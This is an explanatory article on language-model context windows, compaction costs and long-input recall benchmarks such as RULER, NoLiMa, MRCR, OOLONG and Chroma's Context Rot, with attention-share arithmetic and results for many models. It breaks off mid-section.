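# Recall and compaction in long AI tasks: how reliably language models keep track beyond their context window

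## Context windows and why long tasks outgrow them

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce more text, one small piece at a time. People now give them jobs that last hours or days, such as repairing software, searching archives or drafting a book. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job soon produces more than that. The software around the model then has to shorten the record of the work, usually by replacing it with a summary (compaction), or keep notes in files for the model to read later. What the model can still recall afterwards largely determines whether the end of a long job is consistent with its beginning.

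### Tokens, attention and the window

Before a model can process a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. English prose averages about 1.33 tokens per word. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can handle in one request, counting both input and output. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of one million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 for that model. A request for the maximum output therefore leaves room for about 872,000 tokens of input.

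*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) compares the context windows of current models with the lengths of well-known books. The table lists some of its figures in order of size.

| Book or model | Tokens |
|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 64,000 |
| Window of Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 |
| *Great Expectations* | 245,000 |
| Window of Kimi K2.6 | 256,000 |
| *The Lord of the Rings* | 640,000 |
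| *War and Peace* | 753,000 |
| Window of Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,000,000 |
| Window of GPT 5.6 Sol | 1,050,000 |

Context windows in 2026 usually run from about 200,000 tokens, which Anthropic equates with some 500 pages, to just over a million. According to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026), the start-up Refiant released a model in July with a window ten times the usual maximum.

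The model uses what is in the window through a mechanism called attention. For each token it produces, it compares the current position with every earlier token in the window, gives each of those tokens a weight, and combines their information in proportion to the weights. This lets the model pick up a name from three hundred pages back, but the computation for each new token grows with the number of tokens before it. Researchers have repeatedly proposed designs in which the computation per token stays constant, but Belcak and colleagues note that every popular language model still uses attention that requires more computation as length increases.

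Text outside the context window has no effect on the model's output. The model keeps general knowledge from its training, but it has access to the details of a particular job, such as which file it changed yesterday or what the user forbade, only while they are in the window. For this reason, Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to working memory.

### Long inputs and long histories

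Even a window that can hold *War and Peace* with a quarter of a million tokens to spare is sometimes too small for the source material. A long-input task pairs a short question with a very large text, such as which of these contracts contain a certain clause, or where in this body of code a certain value changes. LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents, includes inputs of about two million words, or some 2.7 million tokens, more than twice the largest window in the table.

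A long-horizon task has many steps, and later steps depend on earlier ones. The text can add up to a great length even when each piece is short. For example, fixing a bug may involve reading twenty short files, running a test, reading the error message, changing a line and running the test again. Belcak and colleagues point out that a long-input task becomes a long-horizon task when someone stores the text in a file and lets the model open it piece by piece. The reverse does not hold, so long-horizon tasks need a closer look.

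Models carry out such work as part of an agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly and performs the actions the model requests. The harness is the part of the agent that runs this cycle and selects what goes into each call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin, describes the cycle for the company's coding agent Codex. The harness assembles an input from standing instructions, a list of the available tools (running a command, editing a file, searching the web) and the user's message. The model answers with either a final reply, which ends the cycle, or a request to use a tool. The harness runs the requested tool, adds the request and the result to the end of the input, and calls the model again.

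*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a user asks Codex to fix a type error in a Python file. On the first call, the model requests the file, and the harness appends its contents to the input. On the second call, the model finds the fault on line 42 and requests a patch, and the harness appends a confirmation. On the third call, the model requests a run of the project's tests, and the harness appends their long output. The input has now grown past the size at which Codex has to shorten it, although the user has typed only one sentence.

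The transcript is the full record of messages, actions and results in a session. An agent can store a transcript of any length on disk, but the model keeps nothing from one call to the next and can use only what the harness sends with each call. Nearly everything in the exchange takes up room in the context window, including the instructions, tool definitions, images, tool results, and the model's own replies. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. On recent Claude models, the reasoning from earlier replies stays in the window by default, whereas older ones dropped it.

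### How quickly a window fills

For example, an agent might use a model with a 200,000-token window and perform three actions per turn, each returning 2,000 tokens, or about five pages. A turn here means one call to the model together with the actions it requests. Bolin uses the word more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the final reply. This example leaves out the instructions and the model's own words, which would fill the window sooner.

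Each turn adds 6,000 tokens, so the transcript reaches 198,000 tokens after 33 turns and the next turn will not fit. By then the model has read about 3.4 million tokens, because every call begins with the whole history. The model reads 6,000 tokens in the call after the first turn, 12,000 in the call after the second, and so on up to 198,000, which adds up to 6,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 33) = 6,000 × 561. If the agent makes a separate call for every action, as many do, the same 198,000 tokens of results build up over 99 calls and the total rises to 9.9 million.

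An agent that adds *d* tokens per call to a window of *W* tokens reads about *W*²/(2*d*) tokens before the window is full, so total reading grows with the square of the window size. At the same 6,000 tokens per turn, a one-million-token window lasts 166 turns, five times as long, but the agent reads about 83 million tokens in total, roughly 25 times as many.

Many tasks end long before this point. Belcak and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from software projects, and let the history grow freely. The median conversation ended at 32,000 tokens, and the longest reached the full 200,000. The average conversation was 48,000 tokens, but because the model kept rereading the history, it read about 880,000 input tokens per task, or 440 million over the 500 tasks.

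Longer tasks outgrow the context window. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, which *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes as the company's first model trained to work across several windows in succession, over millions of tokens.

### The hard limit

Anthropic's service rejects an input longer than the context window and returns an error. If the input fits but leaves too little room for the reply, Claude models from version 4.5 onwards start writing and stop at the limit, which can be mid-answer. Some chat applications avoid the error by dropping the oldest messages first, so the user's original request may be lost first.

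*How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), by Earendil, the company behind the coding agent Pi, gives only two options when a conversation outgrows the context window. The user can start an empty conversation and lose the earlier decisions and unfinished work, or the harness can replace the history with something smaller. A larger window only postpones this choice for an agent that keeps adding to its history.

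### The cost of length

Long inputs become expensive well before they reach the hard limit, and providers reduce the cost with prompt caching. The provider's servers store the computation for the beginning of an input and reuse it when the next call starts with exactly the same tokens. This suits an agent's transcript, because each call repeats the previous input and adds to the end. A single change near the start forces the servers to process everything after it again, so Codex avoids editing earlier text. If the user switches to another folder halfway through a session, the harness appends a message about the new folder and leaves the old message as it was. Bolin recalls an early bug in which Codex lost the cached work because it listed some of its tools in a different order from one call to the next.

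Caching cuts the input cost of the 33-turn example from about $34 to about $5.70 at the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a model page from 2026. A million input tokens cost $10, a million tokens from the cache cost $1, and storing a million new tokens in the cache costs $12.50. The agent therefore pays about $2.50 to store the 198,000 new tokens and about $3.20 for all the rereading. Bolin describes the work as linear in the length of the conversation with caching and quadratic without it. That is a fair description of the computation, but the provider still charges for every cached token on every call, so the quadratic part of the bill only shrinks to a tenth. In the SWE-bench runs above, cached input made up 420 of the 440 million tokens and cost $210 at list prices, as much as the new input and all of the model's output together. Caching also frees no space in the window, since cached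 tokens count towards it like any others.

Longer inputs also raise the cost of writing each new token, even when the servers have already processed the input. Belcak and colleagues measured this on three models with publicly available weights, using eight Nvidia H100 processors for Qwen 3 Coder Next and sixteen each for GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They configured each model with context windows of different sizes. For each size, they sent requests of random length up to that maximum, with the input already cached and each request producing exactly 1,024 tokens. They then raised the number of simultaneous requests until they found the highest total output per second. Since the processors cost the same per hour regardless of output, producing fewer tokens per second makes each token more expensive.

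Serving at a window of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000 made each generated token 3.6 times as expensive on GLM 5.2, 5.6 times on Kimi K2.6 and 7 times on Qwen 3 Coder Next. Part of the reason is that the stored computation for a long input takes up memory on the processor for as long as the request runs, so fewer requests can share the machine. Even on a small desktop computer that handled one request at a time, several models took about twice as long per token late in a long input as near its start.

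These ratios come from three open models, two of them in compressed versions, on one type of processor, and they exclude the cost of reading the input. Closed models may behave differently, and no provider has published the actual ratio for its own. To estimate savings for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, Belcak and colleagues assume that a token at 16,000 costs a fifth of what it costs at the top of the range, based on the average of the open models.

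Providers often charge the same price per token for long and short inputs. In *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, Anthropic announced that a request of 900,000 tokens would cost the same per token as one of 9,000. OpenAI does charge more for length on GPT-6 Astra: once an input passes 272,000 tokens, the whole request costs twice as much for input and one and a half times as much for output. Even at a flat rate, long inputs add up because the customer pays for the whole input on every call. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history. At $10 per million input tokens, sending that history to Claude Fable 5 once, without caching, costs $8 for the input alone.

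### Effective context

Accuracy also falls as the input grows, even when the input contains the information the model needs. Chroma, a company that makes search databases, examined this effect, known as context rot, with deliberately simple tasks. The length of text a model can use well, called its effective context, is therefore shorter than its context window, and Tirmazi and colleagues describe it as often much shorter.

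The context window is a fixed number that the developer publishes and the service enforces. The effective context depends on the task and on how much loss the user will accept. When a transcript exceeds the effective context, the service returns no error and the replies sound as confident as before.

Harness designers therefore set a working limit below the window. In October 2026 OpenAI raised the Codex default for GPT-6.1 Sol from 272,000 tokens to 500,000, though the model accepts up to a million, according to *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that the higher default would make compaction much less frequent and that testing had shown it to be the best balance for the great majority of users. The surcharge on GPT-6 Astra also begins at 272,000 tokens, which suggests that price influenced the old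 default. Because such defaults reflect cost and convenience as well as accuracy, they are weak evidence of where a model's recall begins to fail.

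## Tests of recall over long inputs

Direct tests are better evidence of recall than product defaults. Recall over a long input is a model's ability to use information in its context window to answer a question. Researchers measure it as the share of correct answers at each input length. To isolate the effect of length, they have to keep the question and the evidence the same while adding more surrounding text. Otherwise, scores may fall because the longer version is harder for other reasons.

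Recall can mean finding one stated fact, finding a fact that shares no words with the question, telling near-identical items apart, or combining many lines of the input. A model that does well at one of these may do poorly at another.

### Finding one stated fact

In the best-known test, needle in a haystack, the tester places one odd sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack) and then asks about it. Greg Kamradt's original version, from 2023, used a sentence about San Francisco and essays by the investor Paul Graham. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests from Nvidia, kept the essays and changed the needle to "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345." The model then has to state the special magic number for long-context. Nothing else in the text mentions magic numbers, so the model can find the answer by matching words in the question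 to the same words in the needle.

RULER also contains harder tasks. In some, the haystack holds several magic numbers under different names, or the model has to return all of them. In another, one line sets X1 to 12345, a line thousands of tokens later sets X2 equal to X1, and the model must list every variable with that value. In others, the model must find the most common words in a long list, or answer a question using one paragraph among many irrelevant ones.

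Hsieh and colleagues ran 17 models on 13 such tasks, with 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the plain needle test. Across all 13 tasks, GPT-4 averaged 96.6% at 4,000 tokens and 81.2% at 128,000. Over the same range, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B fell from 96.9% to 53.7%, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro fell only from 96.7% to 94.4%.

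RULER also measured effective context, counting a length as usable if the model scored above 85.6%, the score of a small older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens. By that measure, GPT-4 could use 64,000 of its 128,000 tokens and Qwen2 could use 32,000 of its 128,000. The threshold is arbitrary, and a stricter one would give shorter lengths.

These models are now outdated, but one of their failures is relevant to the later tests. Yi-34B, an open model with a 200,000-token window, lost about 40 points at 256,000 tokens when the haystack consisted entirely of other magic numbers. It often returned a number located near the correct one in the input, so it had found roughly the right place but not the right item.

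### Finding a fact in other words

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025), short for "no literal matching", removes the words that the question would otherwise share with the hidden sentence. For example, the hidden sentence says that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The hidden sentence does not mention Dresden, so the model has to find it among thousands of others by connecting the opera house with the city.

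In one test, every haystack was 32,000 tokens long and contained the needed fact. The model correctly answered 98.5% of direct questions, which repeated the needle's own words. It answered 56.2% of questions that needed one such connection, like the one about Dresden, and 25.9% of those that needed two.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) objects that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs require outside knowledge, such as where a museum is, so the test measures both knowledge and recall. A model that does not know that the Semper Opera House is in Dresden will fail a question that depends on this fact, however long the input is. The objection casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on their decline as the input grows, because what the model knows does not depend on input length.

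Small models still do badly at recall over long inputs. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (November 2026) reports that two open models' NoLiMa scores fell as inputs grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, from 36.7% to 17.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.6% to 4.0% for Qwen3-4B. The paper's remedy, which adjusts how the model encodes the positions of words, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and 29.1% at 32,000, still a drop of about half.

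### Telling near-identical items apart

MRCR, or multi-round coreference resolution, consists of long artificial conversations in which a user makes the same request several times. For example, the user might ask for a poem about the sea, then a product review, then another poem about the sea, and so on for a hundred thousand tokens. In the final message, the user asks the model to reproduce the second poem about the sea. Google researchers introduced the test in 2024, and OpenAI later released a public version, often labelled MRCR v2, with two, four or eight identical requests in each conversation.

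When a model must reproduce one of several poems about the sea, matching words does not help, because the question matches every poem equally well and only their order distinguishes them. A coding agent faces the same difficulty when it has read one file five times and only the latest version is current. The scoring program rates the similarity between the model's text and the correct poem from 0 to 1, so a model that reproduces the wrong poem can still earn a little credit. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Oolong* that nobody asks such questions in practice and that the test mostly measures basic counting.

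The filler between the poems may matter less than the poems themselves. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) deleted three quarters of each of 50 MRCR v2 conversations, which were up to about 180,000 tokens long, but kept all the identical requests and their answers. The shorter inputs were no easier for the two larger models. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 0.06, which is within the noise, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 0.11. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 0.20, but with only 50 conversations that gain was not statistically significant either.

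A rival statement, which most researchers call a distractor, is text that resembles the needed evidence but gives a different answer. *UNREAL* (2026) tested a related effect on NoLiMa by keeping the right passage in the input and adding either random passages or passages that a search system had picked as relevant to the question. The relevant-looking passages lowered the score more, and the gap widened as the number of added passages grew.

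### Combining many lines

In the three tests above, the answer depends on only a small part of the input. OOLONG, which Bertsch and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University, contains questions that depend on nearly all of it. In one, the model gets a long list of text messages, each with a date and a user number, and must count the spam messages, such as "SIX chances to win CASH!" At about 57 tokens per message, an input of 128,000 tokens holds more than two thousand messages. Harder questions include which user sent the most spam, or in how many months one kind of message outnumbered another.

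For questions with a numerical answer, the score is 0.75 raised to the power of the error. A count off by one scores 0.75, off by five about 0.24, and off by ten about 0.06. The other questions require an exact answer.

A second part of OOLONG uses transcripts of real speech from *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours per episode. The questions cover details such as the number of dice rolls or the first spell cast. Fans of the show had recorded these by hand, which gave the researchers reliable answers. The table lists scores out of 100 for five of the models, with input lengths in tokens.

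| Model | Messages, 8,000 | Messages, 32,000 | Messages, 128,000 | One episode, 55,000 | Three episodes, 175,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |

Most of the difficulty lies in finding the relevant lines and adding them up. When Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct label next to every message, so that models only had to find and count, scores rose by between 0.8 and 10.9 points. The gain was no larger on long inputs than on short ones, which suggests that the decline doesn't come from models misjudging more and more messages.

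Part of the loss comes from models failing to answer, rather than from poor recall. DeepSeek-R1 tended to label every message in its written reasoning, and in 56% of a sample of its attempts it never gave an answer. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of the questions because it had used up its reasoning allowance. GPT-5.2 often declined to try. At the same length, it attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 was therefore more accurate when it answered, but it correctly answered only about 17% of all questions, compared with about 37% for GPT-5.

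The spam question could also be answered by labeling each message in a separate call and having a program count the labels. Bertsch and colleagues grant that this would work for the artificial lists, but argue that users who upload a large file rarely set the task up that way. The game transcripts are harder to divide, since players may discuss one spell for many turns or revise an event afterwards. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a search tool and the ability to run code for up to five steps, it scored 16 points lower on one episode, and 18 points lower on two, than when it just read the transcript.

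### Chroma's experiments with a fixed question

In July 2025, Chroma tested 18 models on long inputs, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. Developers use Chroma's search database to send a model a few relevant passages instead of a whole collection, so the company profits if people believe that models handle long inputs badly. Chroma released its code so others can repeat the tests, but it presents most accuracy results as curves without exact figures.

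Chroma's main experiments keep a question and its needle fixed and lengthen only the surrounding text, testing eight lengths and eleven needle positions. The models refused 69 of the 194,480 calls. One question was about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. Chroma wrote eight needles that answered it, some worded more like the question than others, and measured the similarity with software that compares meanings. None of them required outside knowledge, which Chroma criticizes NoLiMa for requiring.

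The better models handled all the needles in short inputs, so the needles' difficulty cannot explain why accuracy fell as the text grew. Accuracy fell for every needle, and it fell faster for those less similar to the question. The needle's position made no notable difference in this experiment.

Chroma then added misleading statements to the text. One gave the best tip from a college professor, another the classmate's worst advice, and a third a classmate's tip from high school. A single misleading statement lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the text got longer. Some of the statements lowered accuracy far more than others. When the models failed, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to state that they could find no answer, whereas the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

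All 18 models also did better when Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences at random. Chroma had expected the opposite, because a needle interrupts the argument of a coherent essay and should stand out there. Chroma offers no firm explanation. Most real documents are coherent, so a test with shuffled filler probably overstates how well a model recalls information from them.

Chroma ran a more realistic experiment with LongMemEval, a set of questions about past chats between a user and an assistant. It kept 306 questions and asked each one twice, with the whole chat history (about 113,000 tokens) and with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did much better with the short version. Letting the models reason before answering improved both scores but did not close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days separated a gardening workshop from the planting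 of some tomato saplings. It replied that the dates were not in the chat history, which contained both.

In the last experiment, models had to copy a text exactly, which required no understanding. The text was a single word repeated between 25 and 10,000 times with one odd word among them, such as "apples" in a row of "apple". Accuracy fell with length for every model, and the models placed the odd word correctly most often when it came near the start. Gemini models began to produce words that were not in the input at around 500 to 750 words. At 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B stopped copying and wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. Because the output grows with the input, the experiment measures the ability to sustain a long output as well as recall.

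Accuracy can begin to decline even on short inputs. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a passage of up to 256 tokens containing the answer, then added irrelevant text until the input reached 2,048 tokens. Accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on 200 questions that need one passage, and from 57.5% to 30.5% on 200 questions that need facts from two or more documents. The second result is harder to interpret, because a single 256-token window around the answer may leave out some of the evidence.

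### Scores in 2026

Scores published by model developers are a poor guide to how well current models perform, because two scores with the same test name may not be comparable. When Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models collected these scores for *HELM Long Context* (2025), it found that companies had used different versions of the needle test and of MRCR. Google had used an internal version of MRCR that outsiders could not obtain, and Meta had not stated which needle test it ran on Llama 4.

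Independent results cover somewhat older models. Gemini 3 Pro leads on OOLONG. At 128,000 tokens of messages, it scored 62.4, compared with 25.1 for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5 on the same test.

Arjmandi tested GPT-5.5 and three Claude models in August 2026 on two further tests. In BABILong, the text of old books contains scattered simple statements about people moving between rooms and carrying objects, and the model must work out who or what is where. With inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 answered 92% correctly, Opus 4.7 72%, Sonnet 4.6 33% and Haiku 4.5 20%. The comparison between GPT-5.5 and the Claude models is not quite fair, because Arjmandi let GPT-5.5 write up to 2,048 tokens per answer, including its reasoning, and the Claude models only 256. GraphWalks gives the model a long list of links between points, and the model must find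 which points lie within a certain number of steps of a given point. On this test, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 all scored about 0.7 out of 1.

Arjmandi also shortened these inputs to a quarter of their length without removing any of the evidence. On BABILong, Haiku's score rose from 20% to 28% and Sonnet's from 33% to 43%, while Opus's and GPT-5.5's stayed the same. On GraphWalks, none of the four models' scores changed significantly. At these lengths, the main difficulty for the strongest models was reasoning over the relevant text rather than ignoring the rest. However, the median GraphWalks input was about 68,000 tokens, far short of a million-token window. Neither Arjmandi nor Bertsch and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which may do better.

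A near-perfect needle score is weak evidence of other abilities because the needle test doesn't require them. The question repeats the needle's words, so the model doesn't have to infer anything. It also doesn't have to choose between competing passages or add anything up, because the text contains only one relevant item. GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR, which does include competing passages, but scored half as much as GPT-5 on OOLONG's messages at 128,000 tokens.

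The same separation appears within a single test. Some BABILong questions depend on one statement, such as where John is after he has gone to the kitchen. Others depend on two, such as where the milk is after Mary picks it up and then walks to the garden. Opus 4.7 answered at least 19 of 20 one-statement questions correctly at 32,000 tokens, matching its result with no filler. On two-statement questions, it answered 18 of 20 correctly with no filler and 7 or 8 of 20 at 32,000 tokens.

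## Why recall gets worse as inputs grow

Opus 4.7 failed most of the two-statement questions even though both statements were still in the input, so the surrounding book text must have caused the failures. The cause could be the text's length alone, the position in which it leaves the evidence, or other statements in it that compete with the evidence. If the cause is length, a harness should cut whatever it can. If it is position, the harness can move the important text. If it is competing statements, the harness only needs to find and remove those.

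### How attention divides

Attention starts from a score for how well each token matches what the model needs at that moment, and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. For a piece of evidence with the score *s*, the calculation is:

share = e^s / (e^s + sum of e^(scores of all other tokens))

Each extra point of score multiplies a token's weight by e, or about 2.7. Every added token increases the denominator and reduces the evidence's share, and tokens with higher scores reduce it more.

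As an invented example, suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 12, and neutral tokens, which are unrelated to the question, each score 0. The evidence then has a weight of e^12, or about 162,755, and each neutral token has a weight of 1.

| Other tokens in the input | Share of the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 neutral | 0.99 |
| 32,000 neutral | 0.84 |
| 32,000 neutral and three rivals at 12 | 0.24 |
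| 1,000 neutral and three rivals at 12 | 0.25 |

Each rival affects recall as much as 162,755 neutral tokens. When the three rivals are in the input, cutting the neutral text from 32,000 tokens to 1,000 barely improves recall.

But the example depends on the large gap between 12 and 0. If the evidence scored 8, its share would be 0.75 among 1,000 neutral tokens and 0.09 among 32,000, so length alone would sharply reduce it. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured real gaps in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. A model computes attention scores in many parallel units called heads, and they used the 1 to 2% of heads that do most of the looking up. The passage with the answer scored about 7 to 10 points above filler such as "The grass is green", but only 2 to 3 points above passages on the same topic that lacked the answer. On average, a token in a same-topic passage had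 about 340 times the weight of a token of plain filler. Real neutral text therefore takes more attention from the evidence than in the invented example, and real rivals take less, so both length and rivals could matter.

More rivals also make it more likely that one of them scores unusually high. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) assume that rivals' scores vary randomly along a bell curve while the evidence's score has an upper limit. They prove that, to maintain a given accuracy, the evidence's lead must grow at least in proportion to √(log N), where N is the number of tokens that can score close to the evidence. Neutral text need not add to N. Going from a thousand such tokens to a million raises the required lead by a factor of only about 1.4, but a model with a fixed lead eventually fails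 as N grows. The proof covers a single attention step with independent scores, so it cannot predict the accuracy of a real model, which combines many attention steps.

### Position

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the document was at the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. According to *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026), this U-shaped pattern appeared in GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 1.3 and two open models, and designing a model for long inputs did not remove it.

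The effect has become small on that kind of test. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the right document at five positions in a list of twenty. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. Across eight models, the gap averaged 3.1 points in English and 4.6 in Arabic and Spanish. Twenty documents take up only a small part of a current window, but Chroma found no notable effect of position in longer inputs either. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested rules placed at five points in the instruction files that coding agents read. It found no U shape, though the data could not rule out a small one.

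Position matters much more when the surrounding text resembles the task. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called Context Rot Evaluation, which varies position, filler and length separately. The test placed school maths problems from the standard GSM8K set either in the middle of the filler or at the end, just before the model's answer. The filler was other maths problems, with or without worked solutions, or neutral prose from Wikipedia and the news. Each model attempted 50 problems in each combination.

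The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle of about 64,000 tokens. With the problem at the end, every model solved at least 82% of the problems with every type of filler. Zhang and colleagues report neutral-prose results only for the five older models.

| Model | Solved problems as filler | Unsolved problems as filler | Neutral prose as filler |
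|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | −32 | −54 | |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| GLM-5.1 (newer) | +2 | −50 | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | −4 | −18 | |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (newer) | +2 | −34 | |

On solved problems, three of the four newer models did about as well in the middle as at the end. Part of this improvement may come from model size, since MiMo-v2-Flash and GLM-4.7-FlashX are their makers' light, fast models and their successors in the table are flagships. On unsolved problems, all four newer models still lost between 16 and 56 points at every length. These losses did not always grow with length. MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 56 points at 8,000 tokens and 54 at 64,000, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also lost more at 8,000 than at 64,000.

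The results for MiMo-v2-Flash are the clearest evidence that the middle position alone does not cause the drop. The model lost 88 points in the middle when the filler was solved problems, and none when it was neutral prose of the same length. The wrong answers also suggest interference from the neighbouring problems. For the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end, where small whole numbers often match by chance. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results with unsolved problems as filler may show interference from similar questions rather than a position effect. The exception is Qwen 2.5-7B, which lost about 30 points in the middle even among neutral prose.

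When the problem was in the middle of an 8,000-token input, repeating it at the end brought all nine models within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. Putting both copies in the middle helped less reliably. Kimi k2.5's accuracy rose from 40% to 92%, but Qwen's stayed at 4%. At 64,000 tokens, adding a copy at the end fully restored accuracy for two of the four older models that the researchers retested and left the other two 10 and 12 points short. Zhang and colleagues treat the second copy as a diagnostic rather than a fix, because it makes the problem more recent, frequent and prominent all at once.

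With 50 problems per combination, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so small differences in the table mean little. On a second task, science questions at 8,000 tokens, all nine models did worse in the middle, but only Qwen's drop was statistically significant.

These weaknesses would not show up in the scores that the models' makers publish. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues checked the four newer models' main result tables for seven families of long-input tests, including the needle test, RULER and BABILong. They found none of the 28 possible entries, but found 20 of another 28 for tests of coding and agent work. Four of the missing results appeared elsewhere in the makers' documents, for base models or small experimental versions. All four makers are Chinese, and the search did not cover Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

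### How many rivals it takes

A small share of same-topic passages that lack the answer can cause most of the loss in accuracy. Gao and colleagues kept inputs at 128,000 tokens and varied the share of such passages in the filler. Accuracy fell steeply as the share rose from zero to a tenth, and little after that. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, that first tenth caused 58% of the total loss. The attention formula predicts this pattern. If each token in these passages weighs 340 times as much as any other filler token, passages that make up a tenth of the filler already receive about 97% of the attention that goes to filler, so adding more changes little.

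Gao and colleagues then tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B while shortening inputs from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens in two ways. In one series, rivals made up 80% of the filler at the start, and the researchers removed only rivals. In the other, rivals made up 20%, and they removed only random passages. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series until about 47,000 tokens. Below that length, removing rivals raised accuracy more, because almost no rivals were left.

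The formula does not easily explain why removing random passages helped, since about 26,000 tokens of competing text stayed in the input throughout. Either random Wikipedia passages compete more strongly than repeated filler sentences, or length itself does some harm.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues at Meta (2026) kept length almost constant instead. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, they gave two small models one passage with the answer and nineteen distractors, about 1,500 tokens in all. Phi-2 gave the exact answer to 52.5% of questions when it saw only the right passage, 24.5% with nineteen strong distractors, and 30.5% after the researchers replaced fifteen of those with weaker ones. The swap recovered only 6 of the 28 lost points, but this doesn't show that length caused the rest, because four strong distractors remained. The results of Gao and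 colleagues suggest that four out of nineteen is enough to cause most of the loss. The recovery also depended on how the researchers cut the passages. With 80 words per passage instead of 50, the other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave no more exact answers after the swap than before it.

Misleading text lowers the scores of larger models too, and so does irrelevant text. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added different kinds of text to eleven sets of tasks, from factual questions to customer service with tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9.0% with a random document, 19.6% with an unrelated chat history and 38.3% with misleading text written to fit the question. DeepSeek-R1's average score fell by 25.3% with random documents alone.

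### Length without distraction

To test length by itself, researchers need filler that does not compete with the evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried essays, then blank spaces, then text that the model could not attend to. They put each problem's evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end, and the filler in between. The problems included school maths, coding, multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU set, and an artificial task in which the model adds three of fifty listed numbers.

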